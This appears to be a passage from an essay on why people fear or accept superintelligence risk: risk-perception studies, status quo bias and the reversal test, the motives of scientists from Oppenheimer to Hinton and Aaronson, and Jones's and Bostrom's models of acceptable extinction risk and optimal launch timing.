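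In one early study, students, members of civic groups and experts rated thirty activities and technologies on nine scales. They judged, for example, whether people face the risk by choice, whether it is new or old, and whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers. They rated nuclear power at or near the worst end of every scale.

Many of the scales rise and fall together, so researchers used factor analysis, a statistical method for finding such groups, to reduce them to two factors. *High impact low probability events*, a recent review, describes these as dread and the unknown. Dread covers fear, the potential for catastrophe, and risks that fall on some people while others enjoy the benefits. The unknown covers hazards that are new, cannot be observed, and do their harm after a delay. The public's judgments of risk follow these two factors closely.

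People may reasonably care about control and future generations as well as the expected number of deaths, so holding back is not necessarily irrational. Experts also lack their usual advantage in judging a singularity, because there are no past singularities from which to estimate a death rate.

A singularity should score very high on both factors, because it could kill everyone, most people would have no say in it, and nobody has seen one. *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception* introduces the Basel Risk Norms, a set of ratings for 1,004 sources of risk, including AI, nuclear energy and vaccination. The ratings cover dread and how well known each risk is, but they are for AI in general, and the raters may have been thinking of a chatbot rather than a superintelligence.

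The two factors, dread and the unknown, may also be less stable than they look. *Public health crisis as a stress test* analysed Americans' ratings of COVID-19, mpox and their vaccines, and found that the nine usual measures did not always divide into these two factors.

People's views of AI also involve more than fear. PsyPost's *A major new study charts the surprising ways people weigh AI’s risks* describes research in Germany in which people rated many possible uses and effects of AI. Participants tended to see these as risky and of limited benefit. But the perceived benefit of a use or effect predicted its overall value to them far better than the perceived risk did, and the perceived likelihood did not predict it. If people judged a singularity the same way, a believable promise of cures might change more minds than reassurance about safety.

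In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024), ratings of risk and benefit together explained over 96 percent of the variation in ratings of value. That figure is suspiciously high, and people may be expressing one general feeling about each use of AI in all three ratings. The paper cites earlier evidence of a similar pattern across many technologies, in which people see the useful ones as safe and the dangerous ones as useless. People who judge by a general feeling would find it hard to keep in mind that a superintelligence could be both extremely useful and extremely dangerous.

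Two other findings point in different directions on whether the unknown is what worries people. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* reports American surveys in which the strongest concern about AI research was unintended consequences. Views did not improve between 2024 and 2025, although more people were using AI, so familiarity had not yet reassured them. DIZH, a digital research initiative of Zurich's universities, reports three experiments by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi with over 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Participants worried more about job losses and discrimination than about AI threatening humanity, even after reading dramatic warnings. If dread and novelty alone determined people's worries, the threat to humanity would have worried them more. Perhaps people set aside dangers that they find hard to believe in.

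### Preferring things as they are

When researchers asked Californian electricity customers to choose among six combinations of price and reliability, most wanted what they already had. Of the customers who had a much more reliable supply than the rest, 60.2 percent chose to keep it, and only 5.7 percent chose the cheaper, less reliable one. Of those with the less reliable supply, 58.3 percent chose to keep it, and 5.8 percent wanted the better one. It is unlikely that each group happened to have the service that suited it best.

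Status quo bias is a preference for the present state of affairs because it is the present one. Loss aversion partly explains it. People mind losing something more than they enjoy gaining something of equal value, and almost any change involves both. A customer who switches to a cheaper but less reliable electricity supply feels the extra power cuts more than the savings.

Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, suspected that status quo bias lay behind much of the opposition to improving human abilities, and they proposed a way to detect it. Suppose someone thinks that a safe treatment to raise average IQ from 100 to 105 would do more harm than good, perhaps because smarter people would invent worse weapons. Bostrom and Ord would ask her whether lowering the average to 95 would be good, since by her reasoning that should make the world safer.

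Suppose someone opposes raising the average IQ from 100 to 105. Asked whether lowering it to 95 would be better, she will probably say no. She then believes that 100 is better than both, and she should be able to say why. The average could have been almost anything, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if it were exactly the best level. If she can't give a reason, Bostrom and Ord suspect that she prefers 100 because it is what people have now.

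The President's Council on Bioethics, which advised the American government, had misgivings about much longer lives and wondered whether people already lived too long. It said that it did not want shorter lives and did not consider the present length ideal, but it did not pursue the question further.

### Good reasons for staying put

A person can pass the reversal test by giving a reason for keeping things as they are, for example by arguing that evolution has already found the best level, as it probably has for heart size. Bostrom and Ord think this argument fails for intelligence. Large brains used to be a burden because food was scarce and birth was dangerous, and evolution favours traits that lead to more descendants, whether or not they help people live well.

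The cost of changing is a better reason to hold back. The metric system may be superior, but the United States could still be right not to adopt it, because switching would be expensive. Bostrom and Ord accept that making everyone four inches taller would be pointless, since clothes, buildings and vehicles would no longer fit. They doubt that this objection applies to raising intelligence, because the transition would happen only once and the benefits would be permanent.

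Bostrom and Ord add a thought experiment to separate such costs from bias. In it, a poison enters the water supply and will slightly damage everyone's brain. Doctors can prevent the loss with a treatment that permanently raises intelligence by the same amount, and most people would want it. Years later the poison disappears, so everyone is about to become cleverer than before. Hardly anyone would put poison back in the water to stop this. Bostrom and Ord argue that if becoming cleverer this way would be good, it is hard to see why using the treatment without any poison would be bad.

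Other philosophers defend the preference for what exists. Cohen (2011), in *Rescuing conservatism*, argues that people have reason to keep a valuable thing even when they could replace it with something more valuable. Nebel (2015), in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, illustrates this with the Book of Job. God lets Satan kill Job's children and later gives him ten more, but the new children do not make up for the dead ones. Similarly, raising or lowering human intelligence might damage ways of life that people value, and someone who cares about those ways of life can consistently oppose both changes.

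Nebel calls this only a partial rescue, because large enough benefits could outweigh the reason to preserve what exists. That reason also does not extend to poverty or disease, but it applies especially strongly to a singularity that replaced people with superior minds. Even if those minds led better lives than humans do, a person who agreed with Cohen could still object to the replacement.

Clarke (2016), in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, accepts that the burden of proof can fall on defenders of the status quo, but argues that the reversal test is useful in fewer cases than Bostrom and Ord thought.

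### Changes that cannot be undone

The reversal test works best for small changes to something that comes in degrees. Bostrom and Ord concede in a footnote that it gives a less definite answer when the change is very large. The best level could plausibly lie between two distant extremes, so someone can reject both a superintelligence and a return to the Stone Age without thinking that the present is perfect.

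The test is better suited to the speed of AI development. People who oppose speeding it up can be asked whether slowing it down would be good. Many opponents of a singularity would say yes, so they pass the test, whether or not their view is right. Someone who thinks that both a faster and a slower pace would be worse is under more pressure to justify that view.

Permanence is another reason for caution, and it does not depend on bias. Suppose a change is equally likely to make life 10 points better or 10 points worse. If people can try it briefly and undo it, they will keep it only if it turns out well, so it is worth (10 + 0)/2 = 5 points on average. If they cannot undo it, it is worth (10 − 10)/2 = 0. But if they could learn the result in advance, waiting would be worth 5 points, minus whatever they lost through the delay. The same reasoning applies against a permanent reduction in intelligence,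 so a person can consistently reject both changes on these grounds.

In reply to a simpler argument from risk, Bostrom and Ord say that uncertainty alone is no reason to refuse a change, because the result could also be better than anyone expects. They imagine a tribe of *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, debating whether to become as intelligent as modern people. The tribe could not have foreseen literature, music or humour, though its species died out and never enjoyed them.

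They also point out that delay has its own dangers, since greater intelligence might help people prevent pandemics and other disasters. Delay is therefore worthwhile only if people learn something useful in the meantime. If Vinge was right that nobody can know much about the aftermath beforehand, people might learn little from a long wait about what a superintelligence would do. The case for waiting is much better if tests on weaker systems can reveal how stronger ones will behave.

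Status quo bias may not hold people back for long, because it favors whatever they have now. Nebel discusses a model by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman in which a person prefers whichever of two things she already has. If AI improved a little every year, the status quo that people wanted to keep would keep changing too. Someone who would have refused all the changes at the start might accept each one as it came.

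## Curiosity among scientists who build dangerous technology

If a singularity comes through AI, a small number of researchers will have built the machines that start it, so their attitudes matter more than most people's. Some of them have said that they do dangerous work because it is so interesting. Nuclear physicists said much the same before them, and the records they left make it possible to check whether curiosity was really their motive.

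### "Technically sweet"

J. Robert Oppenheimer directed the laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, that built the first atomic bombs. In 1954 the US Atomic Energy Commission held a hearing on whether he was a security risk, partly because some officials suspected him of slowing work on the hydrogen bomb. *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer* (Polenberg, 2002) reprints much of the testimony, including a remark that people have since quoted as a confession of scientific temptation.

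In October 1949 Oppenheimer had chaired a committee of scientists that advised the government against developing the hydrogen bomb. The committee thought that a determined effort would probably succeed, but that the world would be better off without the weapon. Two members, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called it "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". By early 1951 Edward Teller and others had found a much better design, and Oppenheimer told the hearing that if the committee had known of it in 1949, its report would have had a different tone. He said that when scientists see something "technically sweet", they "go ahead and do it", and argue about what to do with it only after it works. He said it had been the same with the atomic bomb.

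In the same testimony, Oppenheimer gave another explanation for what sounds like a beautiful problem overcoming his conscience. He said that with the later technical knowledge, the committee would have thought it "almost hopeless" to keep the weapon from the Soviet Union, and should have recommended going ahead at full speed. An elegant design attracts a curious physicist, but it also gives him reason to think that physicists on the other side can find it.

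The timing also counts against curiosity as the whole explanation. Oppenheimer said that the committee never mentioned the moral questions again after its 1949 report. President Truman approved work on the bomb in January 1950, a year before the new design, so the silence began before there was an appealing design to tempt the scientists. Oppenheimer also had a motive for his account, since he was accused of obstructing the weapon and stood to gain by saying that he would have supported it if he had known how well it would work. He warned the hearing that some of his colleagues would disagree with him.

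In October 1949, Teller tried to recruit Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos, to work on the hydrogen bomb. Bethe was impressed by Teller's technical ideas but refused after a long talk with a friend, Victor Weisskopf, in which they agreed that even a victory with such bombs would destroy the world they wanted to preserve. He had found the physics interesting all along, but he joined the work only after the Korean War broke out in June 1950, still before the better design existed.

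Excitement helped draw scientists to Los Alamos. Oppenheimer recalled that recruits came out of a sense of "excitement, of devotion and of patriotism", knowing that the work might decide the war and would be part of history. They also feared that Germany would get the bomb first. Bethe admitted that he paid little attention to the moral side until the work was almost finished, because he and his colleagues had a hard job to do. Absorbing work may be dangerous because it distracts people from moral questions, even if they never consciously weigh their curiosity against anyone's safety.

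### Igniting the atmosphere

The atomic bomb's designers did stop to examine one danger. In 1942 they began to worry that an explosion might heat the air enough to fuse its nitrogen nuclei, releasing enough energy to spread the reaction around the planet. Arthur Compton, the physicist who had put Oppenheimer in charge of the bomb's design, thought it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind", according to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*.

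Physicists compared the energy that burning air would gain from fusion with the energy it would lose as radiation. If the losses are larger at every temperature, the fire goes out. Calculations had reassured them before the first test, Trinity, in July 1945, and Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote up the argument in 1946. They deliberately exaggerated the danger, for instance by assuming that nitrogen nuclei react very easily. Losses still exceeded gains, although the margin shrank to a factor of about 1.6 at extreme temperatures. Only a bomb far larger than any then planned could have heated enough air to such temperatures. The three physicists still saw a distant possibility that the air could burn in some more complicated way, and asked for further work.

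Eight years later, other bomb designers made the kind of mistake that can go unnoticed in such a calculation. In *Which Future?*, Nielsen (2026) describes Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb that the United States tested at Bikini Atoll in 1954, six weeks before Oppenheimer's testimony. The designers expected an explosion of 6 megatons and got 15. They had assumed that lithium-7, one of the two kinds of lithium in the fuel, would do nothing, but it turned into tritium, which fuses readily. The fallout exposed more than a thousand people to serious radiation and caused deaths, though the number is still disputed. Nielsen is glad that physicists made their mistake about lithium rather than about nitrogen.

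Castle Bravo shows why a reassuring calculation cannot reduce a risk to zero. Even if a correct calculation would rule out disaster, there is some chance that it contains a serious error, and some chance of disaster if it does. The overall risk is the product of the two chances. If the first is one in a thousand and the second is one in a hundred, the risk is ten in a million. The novelist Pearl Buck reported in 1959 that Compton would have stopped the project if the odds of ignition had been worse than about three in a million. Bethe objected that there had never been any odds, because ignition was impossible. He was right about the physics, but people in 1945 also had to allow for the possibility that they had misunderstood it.

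Curiosity explains little about the decision to go ahead with the Trinity nuclear test. The physicists were trying to win a war, and they made safety a condition of proceeding. They also made the decision among themselves, on behalf of a public that did not know the bomb existed.

### The pause at Asilomar

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species, a technique called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put genes from a monkey virus, which causes tumours in rodents, into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Other scientists pointed out that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer, and Berg postponed the experiment. In July 1974 he and ten colleagues published a letter asking researchers everywhere to defer the most worrying experiments, such as those that would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics.

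Researchers appear to have complied. In February 1975 about 140 of them met at the Asilomar conference centre in California, with lawyers and journalists present. They agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions for experiments they judged more dangerous. Some experiments would need sealed laboratories, and others weakened bacteria that could not survive outside. They continued to defer the most dangerous experiments. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of the research in the United States, issued binding rules for the laboratories it funded.

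The biologists were as curious as the physicists. Many badly wanted to get on with the work, and James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, argued at Asilomar for ending the pause. But waiting delayed them by only months, and they could expect to get their answers eventually. They were not at war, the biotechnology industry hardly existed, and they might well have been the first to fall ill after an accident. Their main funder could also punish anyone who broke the rules.

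AI researchers today have few of these advantages. Large companies compete to build the systems, and nobody has found a way to ensure that a superintelligence, like the weakened bacteria, could not survive outside the laboratory. A researcher asked to pause would not know whether the pause would last six months or the rest of her career. Asilomar is also a limited model of restraint, because the scientists left biological weapons off the agenda and the public had no vote. The accidents they feared have not happened, which may mean that the precautions worked or that the danger was always small.

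### Hinton's answer

In 2015 Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies modern AI, talked to Bostrom at a Royal Society conference in London. The journalist Raffi Khatchadourian heard the conversation and reported it in The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015). Hinton said he expected governments to use AI to terrorize people. When Bostrom asked why he was then doing the research, Hinton replied that he could give the usual arguments, but the truth was that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet".

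Hinton was probably echoing Oppenheimer deliberately. He told the New York Times in 2023 that he used to quote Oppenheimer's "technically sweet" line when people asked him about the dangers of his work, and that he had stopped.

His answer is better evidence than a company's mission statement, because people rarely invent a motive that makes them look worse. He could have given respectable reasons, but he dismissed them. In the same conversation, though, he predicted that AI would not arrive before 2070, when he would be 122, so he was weighing an immediate pleasure against a danger he expected after his death. The conversation doesn't show whether he would still have found discovery too sweet to give up if he had thought the danger was ten years away.

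Later events suggest that it might not have. Hinton left Google in 2023 and began to warn the public about AI. *Are We Doomed?* (Galchen, 2024) describes him as "apparently certain" of imminent disaster by January 2024, when he spoke to students at the University of Chicago. He cheerfully told the class that he had timed his life perfectly and would die before the end. Vinge had also noticed that he was more comfortable thinking about superhuman intelligence when it was far off. Hinton's resignation is an imperfect test of curiosity against fear, though, because he was 75 and had already made his discoveries, so he gave up much less than a researcher of 30 would have.

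### The Faust parameter

Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, was working on safety at OpenAI when he wrote the blog post *Should GPT exist?* in February 2023. Strangers kept telling him that the company was risking humanity's future. He asked himself why he still wanted its language models to exist, and a central part of his answer was "curiosity and wonder".

Aaronson imagined a later model that could explain consciousness, say what came before the Big Bang and prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. He then defined the Faust parameter, named after the scholar who sells his soul for knowledge. It is the highest probability of existential catastrophe (human extinction, or the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects) that a person would accept for everyone to learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. Aaronson confessed that his own "might be as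 high as 0.02", which is more than six thousand times the limit that Buck attributed to Compton.

A Faust parameter is the risk someone would accept, so it can guide a decision only alongside an estimate of the actual risk. One reader commented that nobody could reasonably put the risk from AI below 30 percent, so by his own standard Aaronson should oppose it. In his next post on the subject, *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, Aaronson complained that people had mistaken the 0.02 for his forecast. He then forecast that the chance of the race to build AI playing a central part in human extinction was also about 2 percent. On those two numbers, curiosity would only just justify the gamble. But he thought AI was at least as likely to play a central part in saving humanity, and for that reason he leaned towards going ahead with "extreme caution".

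Neither number is very reliable. In *On being wrong about AI*, Aaronson joked that his forecast was the geometric mean of what his most worried friends considered sane, about 50 percent, and what his other friends did, about 0.1 percent. That mean is indeed about 2.2 percent.

He had other reasons too. ChatGPT had about 100 million users and, as far as he knew, had killed nobody. Campaigners against nuclear power had been equally sure of themselves, and in his view they had made climate change worse by keeping the world on fossil fuels. He had been bullied as a clever child, and fearing a machine because of its intelligence felt to him like joining the bullies. He wrote that he did not yet know which side he would be on in a war between people and a superintelligence. A person could feel this kind of sympathy and loyalty without being curious.

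The main objection is that Aaronson would not bear the risk alone. A mountaineer may accept a one-in-fifty chance of dying to see the view from a summit, but she may not impose that risk on eight billion other people. Aaronson considered a version of this objection, that nobody gave OpenAI the right to release its models. He replied that nobody had given earlier entrepreneurs the right to introduce the printing press, electricity or the car, and asked by what right anyone could now take AI away. This is a fair answer to people who object to upheaval but a poor one to people who fear extinction, because societies survived the first car accidents and could then regulate cars.

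Aaronson's bargain offers the answers to everybody, so it is less selfish than it first appears. But many people may not want them, as the German and Spanish responses about life after death suggest. The bargain also assumes that people get all the answers at once by taking a single gamble. Yet AI systems short of superintelligence have already solved famous open problems in mathematics. If weaker systems can provide answers one at a time, curiosity gives people less reason to take the largest risks.

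### What AI researchers say about their motives

A survey gives a broader picture than Hinton and Aaronson, who are two unusually candid people. *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues, 2025) reports a questionnaire completed by 303 researchers in language technology, machine learning, neuroscience and related fields between November 2024 and January 2025. Asked about their research goals, 72.5 percent chose adding to scientific knowledge, and only 16.2 percent chose building intelligent systems.

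Curiosity may explain the larger figure, but a scientist whose goal is to add to knowledge can have another motive, such as getting a permanent job. The survey also mostly missed the people who would bring about a singularity, since about 240 respondents worked or studied at universities and 59 worked in industry. Still, the survey suggests that a researcher can be very curious about intelligence without wanting to build an intelligent machine.

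In a June 2026 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, the journalist Jasmine Sun described hour-long, off-the-record conversations with researchers at the leading AI laboratories. Nearly all of them expected AI to destroy many jobs, and when she asked what advice they would give an ordinary 17-year-old, most had none. Some kept building AI because they were optimistic about what it would do for humanity. Others kept going because they thought it was coming whatever they did, or because they wanted to secure their own position before automation created a "permanent underclass".

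Curiosity is missing from this list, perhaps because Sun asked mainly about AI's effects on the world and not about what people enjoyed. It does appear in one of her stories, in which an influential figure in the field told her he was much more interested in what AIs would do with each other in a thousand years than in what would happen to people next year. Another worried that "the monkeys", meaning humans, might still be in charge. Sun does not think such views are common in the laboratories, but her sources were anonymous and she did not choose them at random, so we can't tell from them how rare such views are.

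Reporters disagree about how much money motivates AI researchers. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) describes researchers who get offers that are hard to refuse, or who want shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before those companies go public. In The Verge's *Money no longer matters to AI's top talent*, Hayden Field says that ideology and a sense of mission are stronger motives, because these people already have plenty of money. Both accounts could be true. Pay may determine which laboratory a researcher joins but not whether she works on AI at all, and moves between rival companies show only the first choice.

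Sun thinks prestige steers impressionable young people away from safety research. She says "doomer", a word for people who fear disaster from AI, has become the lowest-status label in Silicon Valley, while founders win admiration for promising to replace all human labour.

The most common motive need not be the most important. *Why do some people invest much of their energy trying to discover how to make AGI?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests weighting each motive by how much the people who have it contribute to progress. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means a machine that can match people across most intellectual tasks.) Many researchers may want to look impressive, but if a few obsessively curious ones make the breakthroughs, curiosity matters more than the number of curious researchers would suggest. Nobody appears to have measured how much researchers with each motive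 contribute.

### Comparing words with choices

A quotation can show that a person felt curious, or at least that she thought curiosity was acceptable to admit, but not that she would have stopped if the work had been dull. Famous quotations are also a biased sample, since people remember Oppenheimer's phrase and forget the physicists who said they were doing their duty. A person's choices are more informative when her motives conflict.

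By late 1944, it was clear at Los Alamos that Germany was not close to a bomb. According to Nielsen, only one physicist, Joseph Rotblat, left the project for that reason. If fear of a German bomb had been everyone's only motive, many more would probably have left. Curiosity may have kept some of the others there, but so may the war with Japan, which was still going on. John Wheeler, whose brother died fighting in Italy in 1944, later said he regretted that the physicists had not finished the bomb sooner.

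Motives can also change as a technology grows. *Keep the Future Human*, a 2025 essay, argues that curiosity was the main force behind AI until about five years earlier, when it was still largely an academic subject. Large companies and governments then joined in for their own reasons. Some founders had been motivated by both curiosity and expected benefits from the start. At the Royal Society in 2015, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind described his company's mission as solving intelligence and then using it "to solve everything else", including disease and poverty. Because that plan serves both discovery and usefulness, his work at DeepMind cannot show which mattered more to him.

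Nielsen wrote a book on neural networks that helped draw two prominent AI researchers into the field, and he attended the 2015 meeting at which OpenAI began. He declined further involvement because he suspected the long-run effects might be terrible. He is still tempted to work on superintelligence, which he thinks would be "fun and lucrative" and might even be the only way to help create a good future. His doubts outweighed his curiosity, but OpenAI went ahead with other people.

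## How much risk a self-interested person should accept

A person with no curiosity might still want to hasten a singularity, because it could make her rich and let her live much longer. It could also kill her. Two recent models can be used to calculate the highest risk of death she should accept, and the results range from about 2 percent to more than 97 percent. Most of the difference comes from a few assumptions about what people value.

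### Trading extinction risk for growth

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) imagines an AI that speeds up the economy but might kill everyone. While it runs, consumption per person grows at a rate *g*, say 10 percent a year, and each year brings a probability *δ* of extinction, say 1 percent. The problem is to choose how many years, *T*, to run it before switching it off for good. Jones simplifies this by having all the growth and risk arrive at once. People survive with probability e^(−*δT*), and the survivors consume *c* = *c*₀e^(*gT*) every year from then on.

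Let *u*(*c*) be how good a year of life is at consumption *c*, with death counting as zero. Running the AI for one more year raises consumption by a fraction *g*, which is worth *g* × *c* × *u*′(*c*), where *u*′(*c*) is the value of a little extra consumption. The same year brings a chance *δ* of losing everything, which costs *δ* × *u*(*c*). The time to stop is when the gain has fallen to the level of the cost. Setting the two equal and rearranging gives the stopping rule:

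*u*(*c*) / (*c* × *u*′(*c*)) = *g*/*δ*

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years' worth of consumption. Economists value a year of an American's life at about $250,000, and an American consumes about $40,000 a year, so the left side is now roughly 6. The right side is 10 percent divided by 1 percent, which is 10. Since 6 is less than 10, the AI is worth running. As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more relative to a little extra consumption, and they should stop running the AI when the left side reaches 10.

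How long that takes depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value to people. Jones starts with logarithmic utility, where every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being. If today's consumption is set to 1, the left side is 6 + ln *c*, which reaches 10 when ln *c* = 4. By then, consumption has grown by a factor of e⁴, or about 55. At 10 percent a year this takes 40 years, and the chance of surviving them is e^(−0.4), or 67 percent, so the planner in the model accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction.

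If the yearly risk is 2 percent instead of 1, *g*/*δ* falls to 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so nobody should run the AI even for a day. The answer changes at a yearly risk of 10/6, or about 1.7 percent. Jones calls his two risk figures "completely made up", and nobody knows whether the real risk would be above or below 1.7 percent.

The size of the population doesn't affect the calculation, because everyone gains and loses in the same proportion. A selfish person should therefore accept the same amount of risk as a planner who cares about everybody alive.

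### When more money stops helping

Logarithmic utility implies that going from $40,000 to $80,000 a year adds as much to a person's well-being as going from $1 million to $2 million. Many economists assume that extra money loses its value faster than this. They measure the rate with the coefficient of relative risk aversion, *γ*, which is 1 for logarithmic utility.

When *γ* is 2, the value of a year of life in Jones's model is 7 − 1/*c*. This value is 6 at today's consumption and only approaches 7 as consumption grows without limit. The left side of the stopping rule becomes 7*c* − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption is just 57 percent higher than today. The planner therefore stops the AI after four and a half years, accepting a 4 percent chance of extinction. When *γ* is 3, she stops after 2.4 years, accepting a chance of about 2 percent.

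Jones also considers the economist's singularity, in which consumption becomes infinite at once. With *γ* at 2, a person would be risking a life worth 6 for one worth 7, so she should accept at most a one-in-seven chance of death. Jones's own limit is half of this, about 7 percent, because he here assumes that the economy would grow by 2 percent a year without AI, so people would eventually get much of the benefit without the risk. With logarithmic utility, any risk short of certain death is worth taking for infinite consumption. Jones finds that result unappealing, and it is a good reason to distrust the one-in-three figure too.

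Ordinary growth also weakens the case for accepting risk in Jones's first model. Tom Houlden (2024), in a post also called *The AI Dilemma*, assumed that the economy keeps growing at 2 percent after people switch the AI off. For someone with nearly logarithmic utility, the optimal time to keep the AI running fell from 37 years to 15, which cut the total risk from about 31 percent to 14 percent.

### Why longer life changes the answer

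At least in these models, extra years of life lose their value more slowly than extra money does. In Jones's second model, people normally face a 1 percent chance of dying each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100. He then supposes that AI halves that chance, so that people live for 200 years on average. The table shows the highest one-time risk of extinction worth accepting, in percent.

| Risk aversion (*γ*) | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer life | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and longer life |
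|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0 | 57.2 | 93.4 | 95.1 |
| 2 | 4.9 | 29.0 | 7.1 | 30.4 |
| 3 | 1.9 | 26.5 | 2.6 | 26.9 |

For the more cautious people in the lower rows, wealth hardly matters, but longer life raises the limit to more than a quarter. Jones discounts the future by 1 percent a year on top of a 1 percent annual chance of dying, or 2 percent in all. At that rate, a steady benefit is worth 1/0.02, or 50 years of it. Halving mortality lowers the rate to 1.5 percent and raises the value to 67 years. A person can therefore accept a risk of 1 − 50/67, or 25 percent, for longer life alone.

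A self-interested person who is already comfortable has little reason to take a large risk for more money. If she has a reason to take one, it is to avoid dying.

### Bostrom's surgery

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building a superintelligence to risky surgery for a heart condition that will otherwise kill the patient. He prefers this to the comparison with Russian roulette that some writers make, because people already face death without superintelligence. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone else is on course to die too.

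The paper takes a person-affecting view, which judges a choice only by what it does to people who exist now or will exist whatever anyone chooses. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom supposes that a superintelligence could keep everybody as healthy as a 20-year-old. In rich countries, about 0.07 percent of healthy people of that age die each year, mostly from accidents and other external causes. At that rate, people would live about 1,400 years on average (1/0.0007).

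Suppose that launching a superintelligence today would kill everyone with probability *x*. The launch would raise life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years is greater than 40 years, so *x* must be below 1 − 40/1,400, or 97 percent. If a superintelligence could not stop ageing and added only 20 years, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or one third.

Bostrom's general condition also allows for better lives:

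*x* < 1 − (*q*₀*m*₁)/(*q*₁*m*₀)

Here *m*₀ is a person's yearly chance of dying now, and *m*₁ is her yearly chance after a successful launch. If the yearly chance *m* is constant, life expectancy is 1/*m*, so life expectancies of 40 and 1,400 years make *m*₀ 1/40 and *m*₁ 1/1,400. The terms *q*₀ and *q*₁ measure the quality of a year of life before and after the launch. If a year afterwards is twice as good, the limit on acceptable risk in the 60-year case rises from one third to two thirds.

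The 97 percent figure assumes that the person cares as much about the year 3400 as about next year. If she instead discounts the future by 3 percent a year, her 40 years are worth about 18 and her 1,400 only about 33, so she should refuse any risk above roughly 44 percent. That is still very high, but much closer to Jones's figures for longer life.

### How long to wait

Besides launching a superintelligence now or never launching one, people could wait while researchers make it safer, though some would die waiting.

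Suppose the risk is 20 percent and safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. A year's delay cuts the risk to 18 percent, which adds 2 percentage points to a person's chance of reaching the long life. But she has a 2.5 percent chance of dying during that year and losing the 80 percent chance she already had. That lowers her chance by about 2 percentage points, so the two effects almost cancel out.

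Bostrom turns this comparison into a formula. If the risk starts at *p*₀ and shrinks continuously at a rate *r*, the best time to launch is

*t** = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

When the result is negative, the person should launch at once. In the example, the result is about eight months. The table shows other cases, with and without a 3 percent discount.

| Risk today | Yearly fall in risk | Best wait | Best wait with discounting |
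|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1% | none | none |
| 20% | 10% | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 20% | 50% | 2.6 years | 2.6 years |
| 50% | 1% | none | 29.1 years |
| 50% | 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years |
| 50% | 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 1% | 14.3 years | 75.8 years |
| 80% | 10% | 13.8 years | 15.8 years |
| 80% | 50% | 4.6 years | 4.6 years |

Fast safety research shortens the wait because it reduces the risk quickly. Very slow research can also make waiting pointless, since people die faster than the risk falls. Discounting the future lengthens many of the waits because most of the benefit of a successful singularity lies centuries away and so counts for less, while an early death remains nearly as great a loss.

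Other changes can shorten or lengthen the wait. With a 50 percent risk that falls by a tenth each year, the discounted wait is 11.3 years. It drops to 6.7 if life after a launch is twice as good, because delay then postpones the better life. It rises to 8.4 if people also value their thousandth year less than their fiftieth. Bostrom thinks most people do, since few would toss a coin between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately.

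The formula probably overstates the risk of waiting. It gives everyone the same 1-in-40 chance of dying each year, but 170,000 deaths a day come to about 62 million a year, which is less than 1 percent of the world's population. Most people alive today will die decades from now. At the actual death rate, the average person in the 20 percent example loses about 0.6 percentage points by waiting a year and still gains 2, so she should wait much longer than eight months.

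Bostrom then distinguishes waiting before AGI is built from waiting afterwards. Once AGI exists, safety researchers can test it directly instead of studying only weaker systems, so he expects a burst of progress. A self-interested person should therefore want developers to reach AGI quickly and pause before putting it to full use, a policy he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The best pause in his model is often 3.6 months or 1.3 years, because he assumes that risk falls very fast for the first 3.6 months and fairly fast for a year after that. The general point, that a pause is most useful once there is an AGI to test, does not depend on the exact numbers.

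In another version, developers run safety tests during the pause, launching early if the system keeps passing and waiting longer if it keeps failing. This works better than any launch date fixed in advance, but only if the people in charge are willing to act on a failed test.

A cure for ageing that arrived without superintelligence would also justify a longer wait, because people would lose less by waiting. In one case with an initial risk of 80 percent, such a cure lengthens Bostrom's best pause from about 6 years to 18, or to 34 for people who discount the future less. Critics complained that he treated the cure as a side case and never estimated how likely it was. He agreed that progress in longevity medicine would be a good reason to go more slowly.

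### Who should be in a hurry

People with less time left should be more impatient. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is about four months for someone with 10 years to live, 9.4 years for someone with 40, and about 14 years for someone with 70. People of different ages could therefore agree on every fact about AI and still want different launch dates.

Bostrom adds that people who are sick, poor or miserable have less to lose, so they should also prefer an earlier launch. Jones expects poor people to be more willing to gamble because extra consumption does more for them. Both assume the benefits reach everybody. If a person has only a one-in-fifty chance of getting the life-extending treatment, she can expect about 67 years of life after a successful launch instead of 1,400, and the highest risk she should accept falls from 97 percent to about 40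 percent.

Nobody appears to have tested whether old or ill people are actually more willing to take the risk. Bostrom warns that what people say they want may not follow their narrow interests. They may disagree about how dangerous AI is, care more about a grandchild than about themselves, or give the answer that sounds respectable.

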